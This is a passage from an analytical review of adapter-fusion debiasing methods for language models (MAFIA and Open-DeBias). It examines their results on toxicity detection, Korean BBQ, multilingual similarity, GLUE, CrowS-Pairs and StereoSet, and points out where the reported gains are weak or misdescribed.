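The negative power gives more weight to the groups with the worst results. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75, for example, combine to about 0.82, below their ordinary average of 0.85. The overall score is the average of the three combined scores and the AUC on all comments.

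| Model | BPSN | BNSP | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no debiasing | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Gender adapter | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Race adapter | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Religion adapter | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| All four, fused | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Four fused adapters do slightly better than BERT, and each single adapter does slightly worse. This is one of the few results outside the similarity task that bear on the number of adapters. But as in MAFIA's other comparisons of one adapter with four, only the four-adapter model has a fusion layer, and there are no results for two or three.

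All of the visible gain is in BNSP, which means the fused model is better at catching abuse. The competition was set up to encourage detectors that don't flag harmless mentions of a group, such as someone saying they are gay. BPSN, which measures this, shows no improvement, staying at 0.86.

One of the nine groups is people with a psychiatric or mental illness, a category none of the four adapters covers. Subgroup AUC for this group rises by 1.33% with the fused adapters, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that MAFIA can help with biases not seen during debiasing. But this is the smallest gain of the nine. The other eight average 2.7%, and the largest is 3.93%, for gay and lesbian people. The gain could also be chance, because only 511 test comments mention mental illness and the researchers report one run.

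Even if the gain is real, it may not come from debiasing. The large fusion layer may have helped the model learn the task better, which would tend to improve results for every group. To separate these two explanations, the researchers would need to test the same fusion layer over adapters with no debiasing training. Testing each subset of adapters on this group would also show whether the benefit grows with the number of adapters.

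### Korean questions after English training

Rani and colleagues also trained five adapters and a fusion layer on English BBQ questions in the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. They then tested the model on Korean questions without using any Korean debiasing data.

| Category | Ambiguous: before | Ambiguous: after | Disambiguated: before | Disambiguated: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
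| Disability status | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Gender identity | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Nationality | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Physical appearance | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Race/ethnicity | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Religion | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.68 |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 84%. Averaged over the nine categories, ambiguous accuracy rises from 0.52 to 0.87 and disambiguated accuracy from 0.57 to 0.83. A blanket preference for "unknown" would have lowered disambiguated accuracy, so the adapters must have taught this model more than that preference. They may have taught it to read BBQ-style questions, which works in Korean because the model represents the two languages in similar ways.

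The paper labels the "before" model as pretrained only, but it had probably already been trained on RACE. A model that ignores the context would answer "unknown" equally often in both conditions, so its two accuracies could not add up to more than 1. The "before" model's accuracies on socioeconomic status add up to 1.36, so it was evidently using the context. If it had already been trained on RACE, the improvement is more impressive than it would be over an untrained baseline.

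It is also somewhat unclear what the Korean questions were, because Rani and colleagues wrongly call the dataset, KoBBQ, a direct translation of BBQ. In *KoBBQ*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark for South Korea. They dropped templates that make no sense there, such as one about which family owns guns, and changed the groups in others. BBQ links drug use with poverty, for example, while the Korean stereotype links it with wealth. They also added local details to templates that kept the same stereotype, such as replacing Walmart with the supermarket chain E-Mart.

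Jin and colleagues then asked 100 South Koreans about each stereotype and removed any that more than half of them did not know. The final set has 268 templates and 76,048 questions. They also merged race and nationality into one category and added four others: region of origin within Korea, family structure, political orientation and educational background.

The Open-DeBias results include none of the four new categories and have separate rows for race and nationality, which matches the English BBQ. The researchers may have tested on a plain translation of BBQ, or regrouped KoBBQ's questions and left some out. A translation would still test whether debiasing carries over to Korean, but its stereotypes would be American, and many of its questions would be Korean versions of templates from training.

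The four Korean categories would have been a much harder test because they combine an unseen language with unseen biases. Jin and colleagues found that most of the large language models they tested had high bias scores on the newly written questions, so there was bias to correct.

Religion has the lowest ambiguous score, 0.62, although the main English model has an adapter for it. Rani and colleagues give no English scores for XLM-RoBERTa, so it is unclear whether such losses come from the change of language or from the model.

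### Eight languages and a wider gender gap

Jain and colleagues tested more languages, on sentence similarity, a task where it is less obvious how the adapters would help. They debiased multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa using English text, trained the fusion layer for the task, and measured useful fairness in English, French, Italian, Hindi, Tamil, Marathi, Swahili and Gujarati. Lauscher and colleagues had already found that gender debiasing carried over from English to other languages, but mostly to those with plenty of training text, and they did not measure how well the model still did its task.

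The four fused adapters improved useful fairness in every language except Swahili, where the score fell significantly for multilingual BERT but rose notably for XLM-R. Jain and colleagues suggest that differences in the two models' pretraining may be responsible. A shortage of text does not explain the fall by itself, because the score improved in Marathi, which is in the same language-resource class as Swahili.

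Translation errors add uncertainty to these results. Jain and colleagues machine-translated the test sentences, and native speakers checked 50 sentence pairs in each of five languages. They judged all 50 Tamil translations correct, about 90% of the Hindi and Marathi ones, 86% of the Swahili and 80% of the Gujarati. They did not check the French and Italian sentences. The Gujarati translations had more errors than the Swahili ones, yet the Gujarati results still improved, so translation errors probably don't explain the Swahili result.

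The more serious problem is that the measure, useful fairness, can rise even as the gap between groups widens. The English results for XLM-R are an extreme case.

| XLM-R | Correlation | Gender gap | Race gap | Religion gap | Useful fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Four fused adapters | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

Useful fairness triples while the gender gap more than quadruples, so a developer who looked only at the combined score would conclude that debiasing had worked very well.

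The original gap of 0.11 probably didn't indicate fairness. With a correlation of 0.20, the model had barely learned to rate similarity, so its ratings may have varied too little to show a large gap. As it learned the task, its ratings could vary more and some gaps could grow. But the race and religion gaps shrank, so a wider range of ratings cannot fully explain the change in the gender gap.

Jain and colleagues offer another explanation. XLM-R, which was trained on far more text than BERT, already showed almost no gender bias on StereoSet, and training the gender adapter on Wikipedia may have narrowed its knowledge. They suspect that a smaller set of adapters would work better on this model. This is the only case where a larger set seems like it might do real harm in a multilingual model, but they did not have the computing resources to test the subsets.

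For languages other than English, the paper reports only useful fairness, which combines the correlation and the gap, and doesn't give the two separately. XLM-R's English score started so low that its gains in other languages, including Swahili, may also come mainly from learning the task. The fifteen adapter combinations on multilingual BERT covered only English. The gender and profession adapters together scored slightly higher there than all four, but it is unknown whether that pair would also do well in Hindi or Swahili.

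### Other tasks, without further training

Unlike MAFIA's tests, those that Rani and colleagues ran on other tasks involve no new training. All of them use five adapters.

The most informative task is CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. DeBERTa scores 0.624 after RACE training and 0.694 with the debiasing adapters. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 0.20, and the model starts far enough above this that serious damage would show. The options usually don't include "unknown", so a model that had merely learned to prefer that answer would gain nothing. The adapters evidently did not harm the model's ability to answer these questions. They may have improved it because BBQ gave the model more practice with multiple-choice questions, which has little to do with bias.

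The results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, are much less useful because most of the scores are near chance. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the six two-answer tasks for which the paper reports accuracy.

| Task | What the model decides | RACE training only | Five adapters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
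| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence with a pronoun replaced follows | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The debiased model's accuracy more than doubled on MRPC and fell by nearly half on QQP, but neither change reflects a real change in ability. If one model gives the same answer to every item and another always gives the opposite answer, their scores add up to 1, as they do here apart from rounding. About 68% of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so the debiased model was apparently answering "yes" every time and the original model "no".

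The likely reason is the output layer. A model that has learned to choose among written answers needs a new final layer to produce labels such as "paraphrase", and that layer's weights are random until it is trained on the task. A model could score 0.50 whether it had kept all of its ability or lost most of it, so the result is almost no evidence about the rest of the model. With training, models of this size get above 90% on several of these tasks.

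This matters because tests like GLUE are used to measure how much performance a model loses through debiasing. The steering vectors' loss on MMLU was visible only because the model did well on that test beforehand. A fair comparison on GLUE would train the same task adapter on top of the model twice, once with the debiasing adapters and once without.

DeBERTa does better on a few tasks. Its accuracy on RTE rises from 0.47 to 0.68, and its correlation with human ratings on STS-B, the similarity task, rises from −0.07 to 0.36. A model that always gave the same answer would not score this well. The STS-B score is still poor compared with the 0.78 that BERT reaches with a trained task adapter, and because the output weights are random, another run might give quite different figures. The GLUE results cannot be strong evidence that the method preserves usefulness, although the paper describes them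 that way.

### Stereotypes in word probabilities

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet can be used to check whether debiasing a model on questions also changes its underlying associations. A model that has only learned when to answer "unknown" should still assign higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to others.

On CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50, Rani and colleagues report that the average distance from 50 over nine categories falls from 13.6 to 10.2 for DeBERTa and from 17.6 to 9.8 for RoBERTa. They conclude that their method brings scores closer to 50 in every category, but DeBERTa's disability score moves further away, from 56.7 to 61.0.

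The distance from 50 also doesn't show the direction of the change. These are the actual scores for some of the categories, and the average for all nine.

| Category | DeBERTa: before | DeBERTa: after | RoBERTa: before | RoBERTa: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 37.6 | 56.7 | 69.2 | 39.5 |
| Nationality | 35.2 | 62.9 | 56.6 | 42.8 |
| Religion | 27.6 | 60.6 | 72.4 | 59.0 |
| Gender identity | 55.3 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 45.8 |
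| All nine, average | 52.6 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 46.3 |

Before debiasing, DeBERTa assigned a higher probability to the less stereotyped sentence in most pairs about race, nationality and religion. After debiasing, the more stereotyped sentence was the more probable one in most pairs in all nine categories. The category scores moved closer to 50% on average, but the average share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence was more probable rose from 53% to 60%.

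RoBERTa's average score changes in the opposite direction and by more, falling from 67.6 to 46.3. This would be a large reduction in stereotyping if the scores measured it correctly. But the same kind of training moved the scores of two similar models in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it corrects their associations.

DeBERTa's scores may not mean much. CrowS-Pairs depends on word probabilities, which RoBERTa learned to give by predicting missing words, as BERT did. DeBERTa-V3 was trained mainly to detect which words in a text had been replaced, which largely did not prepare it to give those probabilities.

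StereoSet does not confirm the improvement in RoBERTa.

| RoBERTa | Language modeling (ideal 100) | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | ICAT (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 70 | 56 | 61 |
| RACE training only | 36 | 47 | 34 |
| Five adapters | 69 | 55 | 61 |

The debiased model performs practically the same as the pretrained one. Its stereotype score is one point better, which is well within the noise, its language modeling score is one point worse, and its combined score is equal. This contradicts the table's caption, according to which the method outperforms both baselines on all three.

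The middle row is odd. RACE training seems to have ruined the model's ability to predict words, since choosing at random would give a language modeling score of 50. The debiasing adapters are added to that RACE-trained model, whose weights stay frozen, and they learn only from multiple-choice questions. It is unclear how they could restore that ability at all, let alone bring the score within a point of the original. The researchers may have added the adapters to the original pretrained model for this test, which would make the comparison with the RACE-trained model irrelevant.
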